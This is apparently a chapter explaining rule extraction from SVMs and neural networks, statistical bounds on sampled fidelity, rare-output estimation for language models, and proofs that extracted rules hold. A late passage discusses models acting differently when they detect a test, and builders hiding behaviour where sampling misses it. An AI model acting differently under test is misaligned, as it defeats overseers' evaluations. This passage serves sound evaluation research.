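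The best set of box rules has one rule per species, and each rule uses all four measurements. The rules for two of the species overlap, so a flower with petals 5 cm long and 1.5 cm wide, and sepals of ordinary size, satisfies both. No rule covers flowers with petals longer than 6.51 cm. The rule for the third species, *Iris setosa*, requires a petal length between 1.90 and 2.03 cm. This must be a misprint, because almost every setosa in the data has shorter petals.

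The clustering step is slow, and Martens, Huysmans and colleagues suggest using a relevance vector machine instead. This related model also keeps only some of its training examples, but they tend to lie away from the decision surface and look more typical of their class, so they could serve directly as prototypes.

### Filling one side of a flat surface

In *System and method for feature identification in digital images*, a Siemens patent application, Fung, Sandilya and Rao (2005) describe a method for linear support vector machines only. They wanted to explain systems that look for tumours and polyps in medical scans. According to the application, the US Food and Drug Administration had indicated that it might require smaller clinical trials for systems that could explain their conclusions.

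The method fills the region on one side of the surface with boxes that don't overlap:

1. Rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1 over the range of the data. Reverse features where necessary, so that raising any feature moves a case towards the surface.
2. Find the best box with one corner at zero and the opposite corner on the surface.
3. Convert the box back to the original units and save it as a rule.
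4. Remove the training examples that the box covers. With n features, the rest of the region divides into n separate pieces.
5. Repeat the procedure in each piece that still contains training examples, until none are left or the search reaches a depth limit, typically below 20.

"Best" can mean either of two things. One version looks for the box with the largest volume. After rescaling, the surface has the form $w_1y_1 + \dots + w_ny_n = 1$ with positive weights, and the volume is the product of the y's. The product is largest when every feature contributes equally to the sum, which gives

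$$y_i = \frac{1}{n\,w_i}$$

If this exceeds 1 for some feature, the method sets that feature to 1 and divides the rest of the sum equally among the others. The other version looks for the box that covers the most training examples. It approximates this box with a linear program (a standard type of optimisation problem) that minimises how far examples stick out of the box.

On the bank's approval side, the rescaled features are income's shortfall below $60,000, divided by 40,000, and debt's excess over $10,000, divided by 10,000. Their weights are 1.778 and 0.222. The formula gives 0.28 for income and 2.25 for debt. Rescaled debt can't exceed 1, so the method sets it to 1, which leaves (1 − 0.222) / 1.778 = 0.4375 for income. In dollars, the rule is "approve if income is at least $42,500 and debt is at most $20,000".

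This rule covers both borrowers who repaid, so the method stops after one box. Within the range of the data, the box fills seven eighths of the region that the machine approves. The eighth outside the box includes an applicant with an income of $41,000 and a debt of $10,000.

Every box lies entirely on one side of the surface, so the machine gives the same answer as the rule for any case that satisfies it. If the bank extracts rules only for approvals and declines everyone else, it will approve only people whom the machine would approve, though it may decline some of them. SVM+Prototypes doesn't guarantee this, because a box can have all its corners on one side of a curved surface and still contain a region of the other class, and because step 6 keeps boxes that failed the test.

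Martens, Huysmans and colleagues object that each rule contains a condition on every feature, which would make the rules unreadable when there are many features. Fung and colleagues partly avoid this by training the machine with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so removes those features from the rules.

The patent application also proposes a way to explain a single decision. The method finds the point on the surface closest to the case and uses it as a corner of a box centred on the case. For borrower A, that point is an income of $40,000 and a debt of $15,000, so the explanation is "approved because income is between $40,000 and $60,000 and debt is between $5,000 and $15,000". This is correct for everyone in the box, but the widths of the ranges are misleading. They are proportional to the weights, so debt gets the narrower range because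 it matters less, while a reader would probably assume that it matters more.

*Rule Extraction from Linear Support Vector Machines via Mathematical Programming* (Fung, Sandilya and Rao, 2008) proves that the algorithm converges under both criteria and applies it to data on detecting lung cancer.

### Why boxes fit a slanted surface badly

The bank's first box did well because the surface depends mostly on income, so it is nearly parallel to one side of the box. Boxes do much worse when many features matter equally. One example is the region where n features, none of them negative, add up to at most 1. This region is a triangle with two features and a pyramid with three.

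A box that starts at zero fits inside this region if its sides add up to at most 1. Its volume is largest when all sides have the length 1/n, which gives a volume of $1/n^n$. No other box with sides parallel to the axes does better, because moving its lower corner away from zero only makes it smaller. The whole region has a volume of $1/n!$, so the largest box covers the fraction

$$\frac{1/n^n}{1/n!} = \frac{n!}{n^n}$$

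| Features | Share of the region in the largest box |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.04% |

Adding more boxes increases coverage slowly. With two features, the first box leaves two triangles, each a quarter of the original area, and the next two boxes fill half of each. Three boxes cover 75% of the original triangle, seven cover 87.5%, and it takes 127 to pass 99%. With ten features, no box can cover more than 0.0363% of the region, so covering half of it takes at least 1,378 boxes.

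In practice, covering most cases is easier than covering most of the region's volume, because real cases aren't spread evenly over the region. If applicants with high incomes also tend to have high savings and steady jobs, a few boxes may cover most of them. This is a reason to choose boxes by the number of examples they cover rather than by volume. The drawback is that an unusual applicant may fall in one of the large uncovered areas, where no rule applies.

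M-of-N tests can avoid the problem when the features are yes-or-no and have roughly equal weights, so Martens, Huysmans and colleagues apply TREPAN to a support vector machine for credit scoring.

They also recommend Re-RX, an algorithm designed for neural networks that needs only the model's answers. It first divides cases by their categories and then keeps a slanted condition for the numerical features. Their example concerns clients of less than five years who want a loan for something other than private purposes. The rules divide them into four groups, depending on whether there is more than one applicant and whether they own real estate. In every group, the rules compare the same quantity with a cutoff:

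$$\text{savings} + 1.11 \times \text{income} - 38{,}249.74 \times \text{insurance} - 0.46 \times \text{debt}$$

Only the cutoff varies. A single applicant without real estate needs a total 682,400 higher than joint applicants who own some. This is fairly easy to understand, since a loan officer can learn one formula and look up four numbers, but the formula's weights are no easier to interpret than any other weights.

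For curved surfaces, the method in *Linguistic Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machine Classifiers* finds the sides of a box by starting at a support vector and moving along each axis until it crosses the surface. In the one-feature Gaussian machine from the previous section, starting from the support vector at 2 gives crossings at about 0.83 and 3.17, which is exactly the right rule. With more features, the corners of the box can extend outside the region. If the region is a disc and the support vector is at its centre, the crossings define a square around the disc, and 21% of the square lies outside the disc. The method then adjusts each box to exclude training examples of the other class, but a corner without any training examples can remain.

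### Growing a tree from the support vectors

Barakat and Diederich (2005), in *Eclectic Rule-Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, avoid the geometry by giving the support vectors to a program that learns decision trees:

1. Train the machine.
2. Keep only the training examples that became support vectors, and discard their labels.
3. Label them again with the machine's own answers.
4. Train C5, a successor of C4.5, on these examples and convert the tree into rules.

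Relabelling matters because a soft-margin machine has support vectors on the wrong side of its decision surface. If a borrower repaid but the machine would decline them, their label in the tree's training data is "decline". The method is eclectic because it uses the machine's support vectors as examples and its predictions as their labels.

Discarding all the other examples is risky. In the bank's case, the tree would learn from A and C alone. Both an income above $40,000 and a debt below $15,000 separate them, so the tree program could choose either test. If it chooses debt, the rule declines B and approves D, while the machine approves B and declines D. The weights would have shown which test to use, but the tree program doesn't receive them.

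Barakat and Diederich tested the method on four medical problems. For each one, they trained on one set of patients and tested on another:

| | Hepatitis | Diabetes | Heart disease | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients | 59 | 247 | 223 | 208 |
| Support vectors | 15 | 85 | 87 | 19 |
| Test patients | 73 | 211 | 77 | 208 |
| Machine's accuracy | 83% | 95% | 74% | 83% |
| Rules' accuracy | 85% | 93% | 82.5% | 82% |
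| Rules' fidelity | 96% | 92% | 88% | 91% |
| Number of rules | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The rule sets are short, and Barakat and Diederich note that they don't grow in proportion to the number of support vectors or features. But the hepatitis rule has a single condition and comes from only 15 examples. Of the 59 training patients, 48 survived. If the test patients were similar, predicting survival for everyone would be right about 81% of the time, and neither the support vector machine nor the rule would do much better than that.

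The heart disease rules were more accurate than the support vector machine. They disagreed with it on about 9 of the 77 test patients and were right on about 8 of those. The machine made about 20 mistakes, so the rules repeated roughly 12 of them.

Barakat and Diederich's paper may have switched the test results for diabetes and breast cancer. It reports test accuracies of 95% for diabetes and 83% for breast cancer, but estimates made by leaving out one training patient at a time were almost the reverse, at 86% and 95%. Even 83% would be high for diabetes. Bologna and Hayashi (2018), in *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, tried 17 kinds of model on the full diabetes dataset, and the best averaged 76.8%. Barakat and Diederich used a subset that left out patients with implausible measurements, which could explain part of the difference.

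Linear machines gave the best results in all four experiments, so the extracted rules replaced a formula with one weight per feature, which a person could have written on one line. The rules may still be worthwhile, since a doctor can apply two short rules without a calculator, but the experiments don't test the method on the curved decision boundaries that most need explaining.

### Adding examples near the surface

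One way to make up for too few examples is to generate more, as TREPAN does. Martens, Huysmans and colleagues illustrate this with a synthetic problem in which two classes overlap heavily. A support vector machine classifies 90% of the cases correctly. Replacing the true labels with the machine's predictions removes the overlap and leaves a clean border, which 1,500 random points labelled by the machine make easy to see. A rule learner then has a simpler task than it would with the original data.

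Random points are wasteful, because most of them lie far from the surface, where a few examples would do. Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) developed the Active Learning-Based Approach (ALBA), which concentrates them where the classes meet:

1. Train the machine and replace the training labels with its answers.
2. Pick support vectors at random and generate new examples close to them.
3. Label the new examples with the machine.
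4. Give the original and new examples to an ordinary rule or tree learner.

For the bank, the new examples might include an applicant near A with an income of $45,000 and a debt of $18,000, whom the machine approves, and one near C with an income of $35,000 and a debt of $12,000, whom it declines. Either example rules out the mistaken test on debt, while the test on income still works for both.

ALBA's examples show the exact position of the surface more precisely than TREPAN's, but they are less representative of the cases that the machine will classify. Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel report that the extra examples made the rules more accurate and easier to understand on several public data sets.

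ALBA assumes that support vectors lie close to the surface, but those on the wrong side can be far from it. New examples generated around a distant support vector may all receive the same label, so they do little to locate the surface. Choosing starting points where the machine's score is close to zero would avoid this problem and also work for neural networks and other models that don't have support vectors.

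### Credit scoring and a comparison with neural networks

*Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines* (Martens, Baesens and colleagues, 2007) compares rule extraction methods designed for support vector machines (SVMs) with two borrowed from neural network research, TREPAN and G-REX. G-REX evolves rules by genetic programming. The methods were tested on artificial data, the Iris flower dataset, and problems from medical diagnosis and credit scoring. The extracted rules were only slightly less accurate than the SVMs and ranked among the best of the readable classifiers.

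Bologna and Hayashi give more detailed figures for credit and medical data, and use the same extraction algorithm on neural networks. The first layer of their networks applies a staircase-shaped function with fixed steps to each input. The decision surface therefore consists of pieces parallel to the axes, so rules whose conditions each test one feature can match it exactly. The algorithm finds the steps at which the answer changes, builds a tree from them, and removes conditions as long as no training example gets a different answer.

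To apply the method to a support vector machine, they rewrote the machine as a network with one hidden unit per support vector and put the same kind of staircase, with 200 steps, in front of it. The fidelity figures therefore measure how closely the rules match this slightly altered machine, not the original.

They tested 25 problems with two classes each, using ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation. The table gives accuracy, fidelity and the average number of rules for five of the problems. The networks are ensembles of 25, each trained on a different random sample of the data:

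| Problem | Rules from networks | Rules from linear SVM | Rules from Gaussian SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 86.5%, 97.9%, 23 rules | 85.6%, 100%, 2 rules | 85.6%, 99.3%, 8 rules |
| German credit | 73.6%, 96.2%, 57 rules | 74.8%, 94.4%, 77 rules | 73.0%, 90.0%, 171 rules |
| Heart disease | 84.3%, 95.2%, 21 rules | 82.8%, 95.4%, 18 rules | 81.8%, 94.4%, 20 rules |
| Diabetes | 76.3%, 97.0%, 39 rules | 75.9%, 95.8%, 46 rules | 76.2%, 95.8%, 44 rules |
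| DNA promoters | 83.0%, 92.0%, 12 rules | 80.8%, 85.5%, 15 rules | 80.5%, 88.6%, 22 rules |

The two credit problems gave very different results. On the Australian data, the linear machine had 14 features available, but two rules with one condition each reproduced all its decisions on new applicants. In effect, it approved or declined people based on a single test, which someone comparing the 14 weights might have missed.

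On the German data set of 1,000 applicants, the rules from the Gaussian machine averaged 5.7 conditions each, or about 970 in total. They were right 73.0% of the time, compared with 70% for always giving the more common answer. Nobody could learn much about lending from such a list, and its predictions still differed from the machine's for one new applicant in ten.

On the 25 problems, the rules from the networks were more accurate than those from the Gaussian support vector machine on 21, less accurate on 3 and equally accurate on 1, with a median lead of 1.3 percentage points. The networks also produced fewer rules on 18 problems. This is some evidence that support vector machines don't produce simpler rules than neural networks, but the setup favoured the networks, because Bologna and Hayashi combined 25 networks but used single support vector machines with default settings. They say they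 weren't trying to find the best model. When no rule applied to a case or the rules conflicted, they used the model's own answer, so the accuracy figures reflect both the rules and the models.

Bologna and Hayashi also compared their rules from support vector machines with later results from SVM+Prototypes. Bologna and Hayashi's rule sets were simpler on average and more faithful, and their accuracy was better or very close. SVM+Prototypes had to use every feature in every rule, while Bologna and Hayashi's algorithm could drop conditions that made no difference.

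Rules are still hardest to extract when the data have many features. Martens, Huysmans and colleagues wrote in 2008 that support vector machines are especially good at classifying text and biological data, which can have thousands of features. They knew of no extraction method that worked well on such data. The largest number of features in Bologna and Hayashi's experiments was 166, in a problem where they all described the structure of molecules. The 89 rules extracted from the Gaussian machine for this problem classified 12.5% of new cases differently from the machine. For some kernels, Soto-Larrosa and colleagues' profiles are an alternative to rules.

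## What sampling a model's decisions can show

How much a tester can infer about untested inputs from a fidelity figure depends on how the tested inputs were chosen. If the problem is small enough, the tester can try every possible input. Otherwise, the tester has to draw inputs at random or choose each one for what can be learned from the model's answer.

### Trying every input

The MONK's problems have only 432 possible inputs, so a computer can quickly run a trained network on all of them and list every decision. If an extracted rule matches the whole list, its fidelity is 100%, with no margin of error and no assumption about which inputs are common. If it doesn't match, the list shows which inputs the rule and the network disagree on.

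A promoter sequence has 57 positions with four possible letters each, which allows 4⁵⁷, or about 2 × 10³⁴, sequences. At a billion sequences a second, checking them all would take nearly 50 million times the age of the universe. Many problems with yes-or-no features have fewer possible inputs. At a million inputs a second, checking every input to a network would take about 18 minutes with 30 such features and about 36 years with 50.

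Sampling can miss what a model does between the tested values of a numerical feature. A bank can round incomes to the nearest thousand dollars and test every rounded value, but the model's decisions may still change unexpectedly between two of them. Establishing what the model decides for all the incomes in between requires a proof.

### What agreement on random inputs proves

Suppose a rule disagrees with a network on a share p of all inputs. The chance that n independent random inputs show no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

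$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If 300 random tests show no exception, the 95% upper bound on the exception rate is about 1%, and with 3,000 tests it is about 0.1%. The 95% means that a rule with an exception rate above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time, not that the rule has a 95% chance of being within the bound.

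The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. A clean test on 3,000 random DNA sequences gives the same bound as one on 3,000 random loan applicants, even though there are 10³⁴ possible sequences. Sampling is therefore a good way to measure common behaviour. With 10,000 random inputs, a tester can estimate any rule set's fidelity to within about 1 percentage point.

TREPAN turns a node into a leaf when the model gives the same answer to enough queries. Craven and Shavlik set both the permitted exception rate and the risk of error to 5%, for which the exact formula requires 59 agreeing queries. The formula in Craven's thesis uses a bell-curve approximation and gives 52, which provides about 93% confidence instead of 95%.

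The number of leaves matters more than this small difference. A tree with 15 two-way tests has 16 leaves. If every leaf had slightly more than 5% exceptions, a 59-query test would wrongly pass at least one of them about 56% of the time. Keeping this risk at 5% for the whole tree takes 113 agreeing queries per leaf, which is still little compute.

Rare exceptions take many more samples to find. For example, a promoter network might give the wrong answer whenever ten particular positions hold ten particular letters. If every letter is equally likely, this happens in one sequence in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. A tester needs about 3 million random sequences for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the exception depends on 20 positions, the number rises to more than 3 trillion. A network with only 20 yes-or-no features has 2²⁰ possible inputs, or about a million, so trying them all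 would take fewer tests than 3 million random samples and would be certain to find the exception.

Each of these bounds holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose a bank's rules fail for every applicant over 80, and 0.02% of last year's applicants were over 80. A random sample of 3,000 of those applicants has a 55% chance of including nobody over 80, and the bank would then correctly conclude that the exception rate among last year's applicants is below 0.1%. If the bank opens a branch in a retirement town where 10% of applicants are over 80, the rules will fail for at least 10% of applicants there.

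### Inputs that never occur

TREPAN draws each feature separately, so some of the applicants it generates could not exist. Suppose 60% of a bank's past applicants own a home and 40% have a mortgage, and everyone with a mortgage owns a home. Drawing the two features separately gives 16% of generated applicants (40% × 40%) a mortgage but no home. No such applicant appeared in the training data, so the network's outputs for them are accidental, but the tree still has to fit them.

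In Craven's telephone-fault task, removing the generated inputs raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%, eliminating more than half of the disagreements.

TREPAN can already partly remedy this by re-estimating each feature's distribution at individual nodes from the training examples that reach them. On a branch for people without homes, for example, it would then no longer generate examples with mortgages. But this made almost no difference to fidelity in any of Craven's six tasks, presumably because a short tree splits on only a few of the related features.

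Craven also suggests using real, unlabeled inputs, which is a better option. Biologists, for example, have large amounts of DNA sequence that they haven't classified. This data is of little use for ordinary training, but extraction needs only the network's outputs.

The same flaw affects LIME, a popular method that explains one decision at a time. LIME makes altered copies of a case, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a linear model that gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Its usual version for tabular data alters each feature separately.

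For example, a network might approve all homeowners and the impossible applicants who have a mortgage but no home, and decline everyone else. A linear surrogate fitted with equal weight on all four combinations of the two features assigns a coefficient of 0.5 to each feature, solely because the impossible applicants are included. A homeowner with a mortgage would conclude from these coefficients that both features counted equally, although no real applicant's decision depends on the mortgage.

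A model's builder can also deliberately place behaviour where sampling is unlikely to find it.

### Choosing the queries

Random sampling uses more queries than necessary when the tester already knows the model's form. A linear scoring function of n features has n weights and a constant, so n + 1 independent queries determine it exactly. The bank's one-unit network computes the total 0.2 × income − 0.4 × debt − 4, so three queries are enough to determine its decision for every possible applicant. An applicant with no income and no debt gets −4, which is the constant. Raising income to 1 gives −3.8, so its weight is 0.2, and raising debt to 1 instead gives −4.4, so its weight is −0.4.

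This requires the score itself. If the network returns only "approve" or "decline", the tester can search for the decision surface instead. With a debt of $10,000, the network declines someone with no income and approves someone who earns $100,000. The tester tries the midpoint, then repeatedly halves the range that contains the change, and finds the boundary at $40,000 to within a dollar in 17 queries. With a debt of $20,000, the same search finds $60,000. These two points determine the line, which is income = 20 + 2 × debt in thousands of dollars.

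Chosen queries can also recover an M-of-N rule. Suppose the rule uses some of 20 yes-or-no features, and each feature either counts in the applicant's favour or has no effect. There are about 10 million such rules, but at most 39 queries identify the right one:

1. Start with every feature false, and switch features to true one at a time until the network approves. The last feature switched must count, and exactly M of the counting features are now true.
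2. Switch each of the other true features to false by itself. If the approval disappears, that feature counts.
3. Switch the last feature from step 1 back to false, and try each of the remaining false features in its place. If the approval returns, that feature counts.

Craven uses Angluin's term "membership query" for a question about the class of a single input. Angluin's work on query learning in the 1980s also covered "equivalence queries", in which a learner proposes a complete rule and receives a counterexample if the rule is wrong. Angluin showed that a learner using both kinds of query can efficiently identify any finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it.

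A trained network can answer only membership queries, and these can't rule out an isolated exception. If a network might depart from a rule on any one of a million inputs, a tester has to try all of them to be sure that it doesn't. A network that follows the M-of-N rule except for one unusual combination of features will probably give the expected answers to all 39 queries above.

Random tests can partly replace equivalence queries. The tester uses chosen queries to find a candidate rule, then compares the rule with the model on random inputs. If the two agree on all of 3,000 random inputs, they probably disagree on fewer than 0.1% of such inputs, even if the original assumption about the rule's form was wrong. If they disagree on one, the tester can use chosen queries to investigate it. For example, once the tester has found a DNA sequence that triggers the ten-letter exception, changing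 its 57 letters one at a time shows which ten matter.

Researchers have extended the linear case to ReLU networks, which are linear within each region. The earlier two-unit network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), is an example. As x₁ increases with x₂ held at 0, the output is flat until x₁ reaches 0, rises with a slope of 1 until x₁ reaches 1, and then falls with a slope of −1. Each bend shows where a hidden unit switches on, and the change in slope shows how strongly that unit affects the output. Repeating this in other directions shows how each unit combines the inputs.

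In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used such bends to recover a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters from about 3 million queries. Their copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than one ten-millionth. Random sampling needs about as many queries to find a single one-in-2²⁰ exception. But their method requires precise numerical outputs and knowledge of the network's general design, and language models are far larger. The method also produces weights, from which someone still has to extract readable rules.

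### Estimating very rare outputs

A language model that answers a billion messages a day would produce a one-in-a-million output about a thousand times a day. Since 2024, several groups have tried to estimate such probabilities with far fewer samples than the 3/n formula requires.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four methods of estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction on random inputs. The models were small transformers with one, two or four layers, and the inputs were of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true frequencies, and selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. A plain random sample of that size would miss even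 the most common of these tokens more often than not.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws more inputs from the region where the rare event is likely. They correct for this by counting each input that triggers the event as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is the input's normal probability and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution.

The ten-letter exception shows how much sampling this can save. Suppose a tester draws the critical letter 80% of the time at each of the ten positions, instead of the usual 25%. The exception then occurs in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the sequences. The tester weights each occurrence by (0.25/0.8)¹⁰, or about 0.000009, and multiplying the two numbers gives the correct probability of one in 2²⁰. An estimate from 1,000 of these sequences will usually be within 20% of the true probability, while 1,000 ordinary random sequences would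 almost certainly not contain the exception.

The difficulty is finding the critical letters. Wu and Hilton's methods use gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the score of the target token. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so someone who can only query the model cannot use these sampling methods.

The main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's final internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. QLD counts how many of these would produce the target token, so it doesn't need to find any input that triggers the event.

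Importance sampling was more accurate than QLD, and both were better than plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling can fail where a rare input is hard to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the function's output as random.

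*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) later compared both approaches on the same models and found that the importance-sampling methods often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because they never found an input that produced them. The 2024 study had adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't normally have. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. It treats the two parts of the activations as independent when they are only uncorrelated, much as TREPAN treats home ownership and mortgages as independent.

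Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into more common steps. For instance, a one-in-a-million event can be treated as six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, copies them, and varies the copies. The variations follow a distribution fitted to the model's real activations. Where the fit was poor, some probability estimates were much too low.

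The best method depended on how serious each kind of error was. When overestimates and underestimates were about equally serious, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were much more serious, QLD did better because its errors were usually overestimates. A tester who mustn't miss a dangerous behaviour could reasonably prefer QLD despite its bias.

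One can also estimate a probability from the weights without running any inputs. Suppose the bank's applicants have incomes averaging 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and debts averaging 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and that income and debt are independent and each follow a bell curve. The one-unit network's total then follows a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.83, so it exceeds 12 for about one applicant in 5,000.

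Hidden units distort the bell curve, so a deeper network requires approximations. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track the mean, the spread and further corrections from layer to layer. They compared this method with plain sampling on networks with four hidden layers, using a similar amount of computation for each, enough for 5,695 samples. The method's relative error was under 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, which plain sampling would nearly always estimate as zero.

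These networks were untrained, with random weights. The method's advantage in estimating average outputs shrank with depth, and with eight hidden layers its most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues expect that trained networks will require information about how training shaped the weights. They have shown that analysing weights can beat sampling on some untrained networks, but not yet on the trained models that people would want to audit.

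Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and study the randomness in a model's answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully in 1.6% of cases when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests when sampled 10,000 times for each.

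Another model judged which answers were harmful, and at these rates its mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

Researchers reduced the number of samples needed by drawing answers from a modified model that misbehaves more often and reweighting the results. This method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and produced matching estimates, but building the modified model required access to the weights.

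Their study also shows how narrowly a sampling bound applies. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request, rewording raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Thousands of harmless answers to one wording may therefore be little evidence of how a model will answer another wording with the same meaning.

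Forecasting methods try to account for untested requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest probability of a bad answer among a set of requests grows predictably as the set gets larger. They used this trend to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from 30% of their reworded requests, and the forecasts fitted the other 70% well. But the researchers split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. Entirely new requests would be a harder test. Such forecasts also assume that the trend continues, and earlier cases might show no sign of an exception like the ten-letter one.

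*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the model's internal activations only to decide how to allocate samples. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by their activations. It copies answers in sparsely populated groups and removes some from crowded ones, adjusting the answers' weights so that the estimate stays correct on average however the answers are grouped.

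In a test with a small story-writing model, the true probability of a toxic story was about 1.2 in 100,000. The best version of the method was about 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by a toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. Estimates from the best version still varied between runs by more than the true probability, so a single run could be badly wrong.

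The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes after sampling. In another test, Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of a toxic story after collecting their samples. Two methods that had concentrated their samples on the original definition, including Angell and colleagues' method, gave estimates that were about 60% too low. The versions that first grouped answers by their activations and later by toxicity were within about 2%.

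None of these studies measured how often a model departs from an extracted rule. A departure is also a rare yes-or-no event, so the same methods could probably estimate its frequency, at least for someone with access to the weights.

A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. Wu and Hilton raise this possibility without presenting evidence that it happens. Some recent language models do generate text during tests that describes the situation as a likely test, although this doesn't show that they would otherwise act differently. If they would, their test answers come from the wrong distribution, and no number of those answers gives a bound for ordinary use. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to include every input that could occur in real use. The behaviour would then have some probability of appearing in the test, but perhaps too small a probability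 for plain sampling to detect.

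## Proving that an extracted rule holds

A rule that matches a model on every test can still fail on an untested input. The bank's one-unit network approves applicants when 0.2 × income − 0.4 × debt exceeds 4, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. Suppose an extracted rule is "if income is over 45 and debt is at most 15, approve". The rule approves someone with an income of 46 and a debt of 15, but the network rejects them because their total is 3.2. A test on thousands of applicants would miss this error if none of them had an income of 45 to 50 and a debt above 12.5.

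If the rule requires an income over 50 instead, nobody has to test it. The total is lowest at the lowest income and highest debt the rule allows, where it is 10 − 6 = 4. Everyone the rule covers has a higher total, so the network approves all of them.

A proof that a rule holds for every input must cover even inputs that could never occur. A rule might hold for everyone who could really apply but fail for an impossible applicant with a mortgage and no home. The person checking the rule can add a condition that excludes such cases, but has to know how to state it.

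### Four kinds of rule

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, asks how hard it is to check rules in general. A rule here consists of a condition on the input and a conclusion about the output. It holds if every input that meets the condition produces an output that meets the conclusion. For the bank's network, examples of the main kinds are:

- **Axis-parallel** ("propositional") rules compare single features with fixed numbers: "if income is over 50 and debt is at most 15, approve".
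- **Slanted** ("oblique") rules can use weighted combinations of features: "if income is more than 30 plus twice the debt, approve".
- **M-of-N** rules count true conditions: "approve if at least 2 of these 3 hold: income is over 60, debt is at most 20, income is at least three times debt".
- **Monotonicity** rules compare two inputs: "if the bank approves one applicant, it also approves anyone who earns at least as much and owes no more".

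All of these hold except the M-of-N rule. Two of its three pairs of conditions guarantee approval, but the pair made up of the last two conditions does not. Someone with an income of 15 and a debt of 5 meets both of those conditions but has a total of 1, so the bank declines them.

An axis-parallel rule is a special case of a slanted rule, which is an M-of-N rule with only one condition. Monotonicity involves two applicants, but Wurm converts it into a slanted rule by treating two side-by-side copies of the network as one larger network. The condition then compares the two sets of inputs, and the conclusion compares the two outputs.

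Before Wurm's work, Thrun's interval method checked candidate rules against the outputs a network could produce, although Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules.

### Why proofs are harder than counterexamples

Wurm proves that checking any of these kinds of rule against a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. This implies that a false rule always has a short refutation. Usually the refutation is an input that breaks the rule, which anyone can check by running the network. When inputs can be any real numbers, Wurm instead uses a list of which units are on and which of the rule's conditions are true. The network is linear once this list is fixed, so a computer can efficiently find an input that fits the list or establish that there isn't one.

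A true rule has no counterexample, and nobody knows how to give every true rule a short, easily checked proof. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with quickly checkable counterexamples. An efficient general method for checking rules would therefore lead to efficient methods for all of those problems, including many in logic and scheduling. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

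### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Wurm's proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three statements or their negations with "or". The question is whether any choice of true and false makes the whole formula true. For example:

$$(A \lor B \lor C) \land (\lnot A \lor \lnot B \lor C) \land (\lnot A \lor B \lor \lnot C)$$

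where ∨ is "or", ∧ is "and" and ¬ is "not". The matching network has inputs a, b and c. It repeatedly uses a function called clip here, which turns negative numbers into 0, turns numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest alone. Three ReLUs can compute it:

$$\text{clip}(z) = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(z - 1))$$

The network works in three stages:

1. For each input, compute a value for the statement and one for its negation. For A these are clip(2a − 1) and clip(1 − 2a), so an input of 1 gives 1 and 0, and an input of 0 gives 0 and 1.
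2. For each clause, add up its three values and clip the sum.
3. Add up the clause values, subtract one less than the number of clauses (here 2), and apply a ReLU.

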